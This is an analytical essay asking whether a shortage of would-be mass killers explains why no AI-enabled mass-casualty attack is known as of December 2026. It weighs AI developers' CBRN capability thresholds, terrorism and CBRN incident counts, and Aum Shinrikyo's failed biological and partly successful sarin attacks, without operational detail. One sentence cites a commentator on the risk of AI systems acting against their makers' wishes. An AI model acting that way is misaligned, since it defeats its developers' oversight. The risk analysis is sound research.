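# Does a shortage of people who want mass casualties explain the absence of AI-enabled mass killing?

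## Why does the absence of AI-enabled mass killing need explaining?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer technical questions in chemistry and biology. Their developers worry that this ability could help someone make a weapon, so several test new models for it and publish rules on what they will do once a model reaches a given level. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released models that they treat as having reached such a level. As of the start of December 2026, there were no publicly known mass-casualty attacks that AI had made possible.

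These two facts have more than one possible explanation. The tests may overstate how much a model can help a real attacker. Or the models may be about as dangerous as the developers fear, but hardly anyone wants to use them for mass killing. The answer matters for any plan to stop AI development at a certain level of danger, because choosing that level based on the wrong explanation would stop development too early or too late.

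### Terms

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer or a government has said that extra measures are due, usually safeguards (refusals, filters, account bans and limits on access). A halt trigger is a condition, usually a test result, that would oblige developers or states to stop training or deploying models. Many company policies contain both. The research organisation METR reviewed twelve of these policies in 2025. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

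Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a dangerous task when AI helps, compared with other tools such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. Models scored well on biology benchmarks, but it was unclear whether novices did better with a model than with the internet alone. This uncertainty was the starting point for a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) quotes.

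Intent means a person's or group's settled aim to cause mass casualties, as distinct from the ability to do so. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a "biorisk chain" that begins with an actor's malicious or misguided intention and runs through design and laboratory work to release. Capability tests concern the later links, so even thorough testing of a model cannot show how many people have such an intention.

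A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack meant to kill very many people, though there is no agreed minimum number. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Here, an attack is AI-enabled only if the attacker would probably have failed without the AI, so having asked a chatbot some questions beforehand is not enough.

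### What the developers have declared

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed mainly against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy calls for these protections when a model reaches the threshold for them, and also when Anthropic cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard.

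The protections are narrow. The filters target extended help with weapons projects, where that help adds to what people could already do without language models. Anthropic did not design them to block single facts that anyone can look up. The other protections guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025, when it published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's abilities and tests. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, which it defines as able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. This was again a precaution, because OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

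By 2026 Anthropic was using two more specific labels, CB-1 and CB-2. A model belongs at CB-1 if it could substantially help a person with only basic technical training produce a chemical or biological weapon of a kind that already exists. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, describes CB-2 as the point where a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the very specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

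In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and treated it as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. According to the card summary on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that the company had "conservatively" placed at CB-1. In the entry for Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, Anthropic wrote that it found it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. The CB-1 label was therefore still a precaution some sixteen months after Opus 4.

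Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because expert testers found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made errors that non-experts did not notice. But in its June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* card, Anthropic called its below-CB-2 verdict a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, it listed an updated threshold for novel weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026). It also placed Mythos 5.2, which it announced on 9 November, below CB-2.

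Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that last decision but asked what higher score would have changed it. The question is awkward because the results he quotes show a large uplift if judged by time saved, but rather little if judged by whether the plans would work. In one of the two test scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no team's report, with this model or any earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

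### What has come to public notice

People do talk to chatbots about attacks. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, opens with a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI. In October Sydney police charged a 29-year-old man who, according to The Straits Times' *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (2026), had told Claude that he would shoot children at a childcare centre. His lawyer called it a stress-induced outburst that was not to be taken seriously. In November Pakistani investigators arrested a 17-year-old in Lahore over an alleged plan to bomb his college, for which he had allegedly asked Claude about explosives. They found no explosives or weapons and, according to Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen For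 Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026), had not yet established whether the plan went beyond online talk.

All three cases rest on allegations. The Sydney and Lahore cases also involve a gun and an improvised bomb, which are very different from the weapons that CB-1 is about. In September 2026, Anthropic described activity closer to CB-1. It said that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported. This is the company's own account, and someone whose research could support a weapon may not want to build one. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) lists the scientists' use of the models alongside cyberattacks and surveillance as activity that the company had stopped.

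Nobody has publicly identified a mass-casualty attack that AI enabled, but the public record has gaps. It would not include a plot that police broke up in secret, a failed attempt that nobody recognised, or a weapons programme that a state keeps hidden. Investigators might also take months to work out what part AI had played in an attack.

### A formula for expected attacks

How many attacks should anyone have expected? A rough answer needs three numbers:

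*expected attacks per year = people able to attack × attempt rate × chance of not being stopped*

The attempt rate is the share of able people who seriously try in a given year. Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula, in which expected harm equals the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. The formula here splits the number of attempts into the number of able people and the attempt rate, and it leaves out harm because the puzzle is whether an attack happens at all. It is crude because ability comes in degrees, and because some people may start to want a weapon only once it looks feasible, so a change in the number of able people can also change the attempt rate.

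As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people are able to carry out an attack, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting one in a given year, and that each attempt has an even chance of getting past the safeguards and the police. That would mean 0.005 attacks a year, or one every two hundred years on average. If AI made ten times as many people able to attack and changed nothing else, the danger would be ten times greater, at one attack every twenty years, but about 95 years in 100 would still pass without one.

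| People able to attack | Expected attacks per year | Chance that a given year is empty | Chance that eighteen months are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 47% |

The last two columns assume that attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, so the chance of seeing none is *e* raised to minus the expected number. Even a hundredfold rise, in the bottom row, leaves most years without an attack. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would still leave about 99 years in 100 without one.

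### Five explanations

Perhaps the capability is weaker than the thresholds imply, so few people are able to attack, and their number grew little when the developers applied their labels. The precautionary wording gives this explanation some support, because neither company claimed to have shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model. There is also no accepted way to estimate from the test results how many people could attack. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk but found too little evidence to do so.

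If intent is scarce, the attempt rate is small instead. The danger would still be real, because many people could be able to attack even though almost none tried. This can look the same as the first explanation. For example, 100,000 able people with an attempt rate of one in a million produce as many attempts as 1,000 able people with a rate of one in ten thousand. A count of attacks reflects only the product of the two numbers. Better tests of models would help establish how many people are able to attack, but not how likely they are to try. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, told Hindustan Times that nobody knows which actor will try to exploit AI's abilities in biology first.

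Safeguards and policing affect the chance of not being stopped. The developers' labels leave much of this out, because Anthropic runs its capability evaluations on the underlying model, without the safeguards it adds to its products. A person may therefore count as able because of a test result, even though the product would refuse to help them. How a developer releases a model also matters, and Anterola and colleagues account for it with a multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. Police also stop some people. The Sydney arrest began with a flag from Interpol, and the Lahore arrest began with information from the FBI and, in Rediff's words, "Claude AI". Such arrests show that police can catch people who type their plans into a monitored chatbot, but we can't tell from them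 how many people with such plans, if any, are more careful.

Attacks also take time to prepare. If a serious attempt took two years, someone who first became capable of one through Opus 4 in May 2025 could not strike before May 2027. This delay keeps the first factor small for a while, because the number of attacks in a given year depends on how many people were capable when preparations began. It can explain the absence of attacks in 2025 and 2026, but each further year without one would make the explanation less convincing, unless preparation takes far longer than anyone supposes.

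Finally, the period may be too short to tell. Under this explanation, none of the three factors has to be small, because they have had only a few years to act. About eighteen months separate the release of Opus 4 from the start of December 2026. On the invented figures, the chance of no attack in that time is 99% before the tenfold rise and 93% after it, so the absence of an attack barely helps an observer tell which rate applies. Even at the higher rate of one expected attack every twenty years, it would take about sixty years without an attack before the chance of such a long gap fell to 5%. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz makes a similar point about another danger, that of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. He argues that the lack of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets the other signs that the risk is rising.

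## How often does anyone attempt a mass-casualty attack?

Estimating the attempt rate in the previous section's formula requires a count of people who seriously tried to kill on a large scale. The main worldwide datasets don't count these people directly. Some list terrorist attacks and others list cases involving CBRN weapons, each with its own rule for what to include. The number of CBRN cases since 1990 ranges from about two under the narrowest rule to almost 600 under the broadest.

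### Terrorist attacks of every kind

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) lists terrorist attacks around the world since 1970. Its definition of terrorism appears in the *T2V Data Codebook* from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Under that definition, terrorism is the use or threat of illegal force by people outside the state to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. The GTD therefore excludes massacres by armies and poisonings for private revenge.

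Most attacks in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) kill nobody. About 25% of those in Europe and 11% of those in the United States caused any deaths, according to *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti's paper for the research organisation GovAI. Righetti assumes that most attackers intend to kill, so he takes these low shares as a sign of poor planning. But a group that bombs an empty office at night may want attention without deaths. The non-fatal attacks probably include both failed attempts to kill and attacks that nobody meant to be deadly, so the share of fatal attacks is a poor measure of how many attackers wanted deaths, let alone mass deaths.

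A few terrorist attacks kill far more people than the rest. The deadliest in the United States since 11 September 2001 was the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, where a gunman killed 49 people. The September 11 attacks killed about sixty times as many. Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed and often approximate it with a power law, in which attacks become rarer by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in the death toll. If that factor were 20 (an invented figure), then out of 8,000 attacks that killed at least ten people, 400 would kill at least a hundred, 20 at least a thousand, and one at least ten thousand. But any estimate for death tolls that no terrorist has ever reached depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data.

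Terrorists have nearly always used conventional weapons. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023), in *Breaking taboos*, write that non-state groups rarely pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that most violent organisations never do. Some people do want to kill crowds, but they usually choose guns, bombs or vehicles. The fear about AI and biology concerns the smaller group who would take up an unfamiliar weapon if a model made it easier to build.

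### Cases involving CBRN weapons

START also keeps a database of CBRN cases involving "violent non-state actors", meaning groups and individuals with an ideological motive who do not act for a state. It includes plots that never became attacks. *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Of those 284, 83.5% involved chemical agents and 9.9%, or 28, involved biological agents. Every biological attack in the database since 2011 has used a toxin, which is a poison that a living thing produces. Toxins cannot spread from person to person.

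CBRN attacks have killed few people by the standards of terrorism. Binder counts 546 known deaths from CBRN effects in 35 years, or about 16 a year worldwide, and at least 5,845 injuries. The Orlando gunman killed about as many people in one night as CBRN attacks killed in three years on average. Binder found that 65 of the 284 attacks killed someone, and the death toll of another 28 is unknown. That means 23% of all the attacks were known to be fatal (the 31.3% printed beside the count of 65 is an arithmetic error), or 25% of those with a known death toll. CBRN attacks have been fatal about as often as European terrorist attacks in general.

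The number of events has tended to fall since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. The decline is uneven because a few groups produced most of the peaks: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Chinese authorities attributed 22 events in 1998 to a single group. At least 43% of all attacks took place near an active insurgency, and every attack since 2021 was in Ukraine or Russia.

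This clustering complicates the calculation in the previous section, which assumed that attacks occur independently and at a steady rate. One determined organisation can raise the worldwide number of attacks for several years, and the number drops again when that organisation collapses or loses interest. A long quiet period may therefore mean only that no such group currently exists. The database also ends in 2024, before the release of the first models that developers placed at their danger thresholds, so it cannot show any effect of those models.

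### Interest, attempt, acquisition and use

The datasets differ in how they separate interest, attempts, acquisition and use. Someone who wonders aloud about poisoning a city has shown interest. An attempt begins when that person takes practical steps, such as looking for materials or recruiting helpers. Acquisition means getting a usable agent, and use means releasing it or trying to.

In START's CBRN data for 1990 to 2013, as War on the Rocks describes them, the category "plot/pursuit" includes both groups that only discussed whether to seek a weapon and groups that tried to get one and failed. "Possession" covers people who acquired an agent but did not use it, and "attack" covers any use. START applies a stricter rule in another dataset, on terrorism and targeted violence in the United States, which includes planned mass shootings and vehicle attacks. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence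 (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* excludes people who made threats but took no practical steps.

This confusion seems to have affected a widely relevant figure. Righetti writes that the CBRN database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a weapon, of which 263, or 45%, succeeded. These totals come from an earlier version of the database and are close to the 593 events and 284 attacks that Binder reports. Binder's table also has a column headed "success", which shows attacks as a percentage of events, so the 263 successes are very probably attacks or attempted attacks. If so, the 581 "attempts" include some cases that were only talk, and a group that acquired an agent but never used it counts as a failure. The 45% would then be the share of recorded cases that reached the stage of an attack, which is weak evidence of how hard it is to acquire a weapon.

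The biological figures are consistent with the same interpretation. Righetti's filter for biological agents gives 130 cases and 26 successes, while Binder's percentages imply about 132 biological events and 28 attacks. Filtering for individuals, with any type of agent, gives 82 cases and 21 successes. Applying both filters gives 48 cases and 10 successes.

Elsewhere Righetti cites the database for only 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom appear to have had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. None of the filters above produces 13, and START's separate database of individuals, which goes back to 1932, lists 245 people who pursued or used biological agents. The 13 must come from a much narrower selection, so it is not the total number of biological cases.

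The table below shows how quickly the base rate falls as the definition narrows. The two rows on individuals use Righetti's figures from the earlier version of the database, and the last row rests on Righetti's judgement from case histories.

| What is counted | Cases | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| All CBRN events, from discussion to use | 593 | 17 |
| CBRN attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 8 |
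| All biological events | about 132 | 4 |
| CBRN attacks with confirmed deaths from the agent | 65 | 2 |
| Biological events involving individuals | 48 | 1.4 |
| Biological attacks and attempted attacks | 28 | 0.8 |
| Biological attacks and attempted attacks by individuals | 10 | 0.3 |
| People with a science degree who might have chosen an epidemic weapon | about 2 | less than 0.1 |

For the last row, Righetti asked whether the person in each known case would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. Rose Hadshar's collection of cases suggested about two such people with a science degree in roughly thirty years. Some cases may be missing from the record, and some of the people in it may never have gone as far as engineering a virus. Righetti assumed that these two errors roughly cancel out. The top row is about 250 times the bottom one, so "the base rate" is ambiguous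 unless the row is specified. Developers worry most about an individual starting an epidemic, and the relevant figure for that is near the bottom, where there are almost no cases.

The table has no row for acquisition because neither Binder's summary nor Righetti's gives a separate total for it. Seth Carus's 2001 survey of twentieth-century bioterrorism does count acquisition separately from interest. According to Righetti's summary, Carus found 14 cases of terrorists who were interested in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired an agent. This 57% rate is probably too high, because the survey will have missed more of the failures. A group that gets an agent is more likely to come to public notice than one that gives up after a month.

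The sources agree that biological attacks are very rare. Righetti cites a 2022 study by Tin and colleagues for the claim that terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen. The claim needs qualifying, because a cult did poison salad bars with salmonella, but it makes sense if "infectious" means able to cause an epidemic. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) use the salad bar attack as their example of how basic non-state groups' use of biological weapons has been.

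### Why the counts may be too low

All of START's CBRN data come from public sources, mostly the press and the courts, so they leave out plots that never became public. The GTD may also leave out plots that police foiled or the plotters abandoned. US state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they stop themselves, and police sometimes prefer not to publicize a case. News can also arrive years late. START's researchers go back over earlier years to add cases they missed, so the most recent years probably had more cases than the data show.

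START's database of individuals could be recording several times too few people. Of the 541 people in it, 187 operated in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Binder thinks this is mainly because American courts are open, and that the country does not necessarily have more such people than others. If people everywhere had entered the database at the American rate, it would hold roughly 4,500 names. That estimate is generous, since some of the difference between countries may be real.

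Abandoned plots are especially hard to count. Binder knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, first planned to use ricin, a toxin from castor beans, and then turned to a bomb in 2016. Binder suggests that many successful conventional attackers may have considered a CBRN weapon earlier without anyone finding out, though nobody has demonstrated this. If so, more people are interested in these weapons than the record shows, and the difficulty deters many of them.

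Ricin is the clearest case of disagreement about the true number. Righetti uses a Wikipedia list to count about 8 public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he consulted felt strongly that the true "intention rate" was above 10 a year, more than thirty times as high. Part of the gap exists because the public list is incomplete. START has begun a trial database of crimes without an ideological motive, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and Binder's percentages imply that about 20 of its 71 events involved ricin. About 62% of all the events were American. If the same share of the ricin cases were American, the United States had about 12 in roughly a decade, more than the Wikipedia list shows for the whole century.

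Even so, 12 in a decade is only about one a year. The specialists may know of secret cases, or they may be counting expressions of interest, while the public lists cover incidents. Private information of this kind has been wrong before. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018), Milton Leitenberg, a long-standing sceptic of such threats, recalls that around 2008 two US officials told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. They offered no evidence, and he notes that no such groups had emerged ten years later. Even a high rate for ricin would not settle how often people attempt mass killing, because some toxin attacks target one person. Five since 2012 targeted the US president.

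Four of those five are missing from START's main CBRN database because they had no ideological motive. This exclusion matters for any estimate of lone actors, meaning individuals or very small groups not directed by an organisation or state. Of the 184 people in a separate START database who acted by themselves, 136 had criminal motives. That database also includes 12 individuals whose plots each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All 12 were criminals without an ideology, so a study of terrorists alone would miss them. Only one is known to have had an advanced education. Their death tolls do not prove that they intended to kill so many people, since Binder finds that large casualty counts in criminal cases sometimes result from ignorance or indifference.

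Counts can also be too high. A private tally that Leitenberg cites attributes 48 chemical attacks in Iraq and 28 in Syria to Islamic State, up to October 2017. START lists only 9 attacks in Syria by all non-state groups over 35 years. Leitenberg suspects the private tally is much too high because it relied on information from the Syrian government and Islamic State, and both had reasons to exaggerate.

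The errors are probably largest for interest and early attempts, which leave few traces. A chemical attack that killed hundreds of people would be very hard to hide, although a deliberate outbreak of disease might pass for a natural one for some time. There is therefore much better evidence that almost no one has succeeded in mass killing with these weapons than that almost no one wants to. If the record is missing many plots, more people have the intent than it shows, and difficulty or policing explains more of the small number of deaths.

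### The Lugar survey

Experts have predicted such attacks before. Righetti reports that in 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of specialists, who put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Leitenberg groups the survey with several predictions by public figures, made after the Tokyo subway attack and the anthrax letters of 2001, that a mass-casualty event would occur within five or ten years. By 2018, he wrote, the threat from all four types of weapon was "very low".

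Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as an attack. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so under START's definition an attack came within two years. But the chlorine added few deaths to those caused by the explosions. No attack took place on the scale that worried Leitenberg's public figures.

Even on the stricter reading, one failed forecast is weak evidence against the specialists, since an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. The longer record is stronger evidence. A 50% chance over five years is about 13% a year. If that rate had continued, the chance of no attack between 2005 and Leitenberg's review in 2018 would have been about 16%, and the chance of none between 2005 and 2026 about 5%. So the specialists were probably too pessimistic, though they could have been right about the risk in 2005 if it fell afterwards.

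The survey cannot show whether the specialists overestimated the number of people who wanted to attack or the number who could. Leitenberg thinks they overestimated the number who could. He describes official assessments in which analysts simulated millions of biological attacks, all with a high-quality weapon, and never discussed who could make one. In his account, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both wanted biological weapons but failed because they lacked a dangerous strain and competent staff. Lentzos and colleagues similarly argue that if these weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have had satisfactory results. On this view, the attacks that the specialists expected did not happen because the work was too hard, and AI developers fear that their models could make it easier.

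## What does Aum Shinrikyo show?

The best evidence on whether difficulty prevents mass killing comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders spent about five years attempting it. They released what they believed were biological weapons in Tokyo many times, with no known victims. They killed more than twenty people in two attacks with sarin, a nerve agent.

The fullest account of the cult's weapons is by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Between 2008 and 2012 they interviewed former members, including several on death row. The prison allowed them an hour at most and no recordings, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk. Earlier accounts are less reliable. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, calls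 the literature on the biological programme a case of "serial propagation of misinformation". Accounts of the chemical programme have similar problems. The Council on Foreign Relations repeats an official American estimate that Aum could make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but Danzig and colleagues conclude that its factory never made sarin. They had thought otherwise in their first edition, a year earlier.

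### Beliefs and the turn to violence

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. A year later he began to claim a mission to save the world from a coming catastrophe. In 1987 he renamed himself Shoko Asahara and his group Aum Shinrikyo. In his early sermons he forbade killing and promised that spiritual practice could avert the catastrophe. By 1988 he taught that only Aum's own community would be saved, and in 1989 he decided to hasten Armageddon instead of waiting for it.

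The killing began on a small scale. In September 1988 a follower drowned during a training exercise, and the leaders secretly burned his body because Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion. A few months later, a friend of the dead man wanted to leave, and Asahara had him strangled. Asahara then justified the killing with a doctrine that an enlightened person may kill someone who is gathering bad karma, to spare them a worse rebirth. In November 1989 senior members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum's followers, and his wife and one-year-old son.

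Asahara also tried to win power by election, and Aum put up 25 candidates for parliament in February 1990. He told himself that a defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction. He received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes, and none of the candidates won. Within weeks he ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, treats the election as the trigger for Aum's change from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it.

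Danzig and colleagues found almost no sign that the leaders hesitated when they moved from murdering chosen people to killing at random. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, did become depressed after the Sakamoto murders. Asahara shut him in a tiny cell for a month with recorded sermons playing day and night. Two decades later, Nakagawa said that, regrettably, none of the violence after that had troubled him.

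### Money and scientists

Aum grew from about 4,000 members in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), it reportedly amassed more than $1 billion in assets. The United Nations estimated that the sarin factory and its contents alone cost $30 million.

A handful of scientists and engineers ran the weapons work. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics and worked for a steel company, directed much of it. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological programme, had left graduate research in virology. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree. None of them seems to have joined in order to kill. Tsuchiya joined after a yoga session in which he felt himself leave his body. He later said that when he first made sarin, he believed Aum needed it to prepare its defences against a chemical attack.

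Aum's plans were often far-fetched. Its leaders discussed plasma weapons and giant mirrors in space, and several members visited an archive in Serbia to look for notes on earthquake machines. Danzig and colleagues see no strategy behind the choice of weapons and compare the leaders to children who tire of one toy and pick up the next. The leaders wanted mass death, but they were also attached to exotic ways of causing it, so it is a simplification to say that Aum wanted as many deaths as possible. Its two sarin attacks together killed fewer than half as many people as the Orlando gunman did with ordinary firearms.

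### The biological attempts

In the spring of 1990 Endo's team tried to produce botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Members sprayed the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the imperial palace, among other places. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. Even a member who slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned showed no symptoms.

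The work stopped that October, when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum expected a raid and removed all traces of its weapons projects. The group started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and released it in Tokyo in the summer of 1993. Neighbours complained of the smell. Police came and took samples, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. The samples contained a harmless strain of the kind vets use to vaccinate animals. Two former members told the CNAS team that everyone involved had known this, but they believed Endo had turned it into a deadly one.

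The number of biological attacks Aum carried out depends on how an attack is defined, a problem that also affects the databases in the previous section. Nakagawa told the researchers that one could count the 1990 releases as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as none, since the liquid contained no working toxin.

### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

Tsuchiya first made a small amount of sarin in the summer of 1993. The leaders then ordered 70 tonnes and built a factory that eventually employed about a hundred members, but all the sarin Aum used came from laboratory work. In late 1993 the cult twice tried to kill the head of a rival religion with sarin. In the second attempt, their truck caught fire, as the engineer who converted it had warned, and one of the attackers nearly died of poisoning.

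On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto. It was targeting judges who seemed likely to rule against it in a lawsuit. The wind carried the gas towards neighbouring homes, and the judges survived. Danzig and colleagues count eight dead and 200 injured. Police overlooked the cult and suspected one of the victims because they had found weedkiller in his house.

In March 1995, Aum learned that police were about to search its buildings. On 20 March, five members released sarin on underground trains that passed near Tokyo's police headquarters. Danzig and colleagues think Asahara wanted a disaster that would fulfil his prophecy and give Aum a chance to seize power.

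Sources give different death tolls for Tokyo partly because they were written at different times. Prosecutors first used a figure of 11, which later rose to 13, the number in the CNAS study and in Zanders (1999), *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A fourteenth victim, a woman whom the attack had left severely disabled, died in 2020, so recent articles such as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* count 14. The Matsumoto toll also rose. Zanders gave seven dead in 1999, and an eighth victim died in 2008 after years in a coma.

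Injury figures vary much more. The official count for Tokyo reached 6,252, but it mainly covers people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues estimate that a few hundred suffered serious physical harm, some with lasting damage to memory and coordination. Transformer counts 50 severe injuries.

### Why the biological work failed

Endo had trained with viruses and lacked practice with bacteria, which his programme used. Much of what a microbiologist knows comes from years of handling living organisms. Specialists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a properly trained chemist could get much further by following a recipe. Tsuchiya learned mostly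 from published literature. He could also tell fairly quickly whether a batch was good, whereas Endo's colleagues never knew for certain what they had.

Aum's organisation also hindered its weapons work. Rank depended on spiritual attainment and closeness to Asahara, so Endo kept his programme through years of failure, while the more skilful Tsuchiya had little say. When Tsuchiya objected in 1994 that his superiors had chosen a worse method than his own, Murai scolded him. Leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) finds that this kind of management and these working relationships held back Aum's biological programme in much the same way as state programmes, even where a programme had gathered the relevant information.

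Secrecy hampered Aum too. It couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist as a company could, so it had to choose from the followers it trusted. Fear of leaving a trail limited what it could order from outside. The leaders were also always in a hurry. They began mass production before confirming that the product worked, and they had two days to prepare for the March 1995 attack.

Haste, poor management and crude equipment also hampered the chemical work, which is why it only partly succeeded. The factory failed, and Aum never learned to release anything accurately. But one capable chemist with a small laboratory was enough to kill people. Bleek argues that so many things went wrong in the biological work that Aum would have failed even if it had fixed any one of them.

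### Two readings of the case

One reading is that Aum had the intent and lacked only the ability. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that if a group with so much money, such dedicated staff and such strong motivation could not build a biological weapon, the task must be far harder than many people claim. If he is right, Tokyo was spared a much worse attack because Endo was not skilled enough, and an AI model that supplied the missing skill would remove that protection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a similar worry about individuals in an essay that Transformer quotes. He fears that there are many malicious people of average ability, and that if killing millions becomes easy, one of them will eventually do it.

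On the other reading, Aum matters because it was so unusual. Zanders wrote in 1999 that it was the only organisation known to have tried to acquire and use military-grade agents on a large scale, and that terrorists in general had shown little interest in poisons and diseases. One reason he gives is that armies chose these agents to suit their own missions, so a group with a limited political goal has no obvious use for them. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The United States trains nearly 10,000 people to doctoral level in biology and medicine each year, as Transformer notes, yet such attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University similarly said that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use a biological weapon. Neither was speaking about Aum in particular, but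 their view allows for exceptions such as a cult that combined skill with a wish for mass death.

The readings are compatible, because they concern different factors:

*expected attacks per year = groups like Aum appearing per year × chance that such a group succeeds*

Scarcity means that the first factor, how often such groups appear, is small. The capability reading is about the second, the chance that a group carries out an attack. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one such group appears every 35 years and has a 5% chance of carrying out a mass-casualty biological attack. On average, there would be one attack every 700 years. If AI raised the chance to 50%, there would be one every 70 years, so attacks would be ten times as frequent even though groups like Aum were as rare as before. The rarity of such groups therefore limits the number of attacks, but it doesn't show that better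 AI would be harmless.

### What one case can establish

Aum proves that a rich and technically educated group can want mass death and pursue it for years, which rules out the view that nobody with resources has the intent. But a single case is very weak evidence of how often such groups appear. If Aum were the only one in the 35 years that START's database covers, the obvious estimate would be one every 35 years. If such groups arise at random, the standard 95% interval runs from about one every six years to one every 1,400. Al-Qaeda also wanted biological weapons, so even the count of one depends on how closely a group has to resemble Aum.

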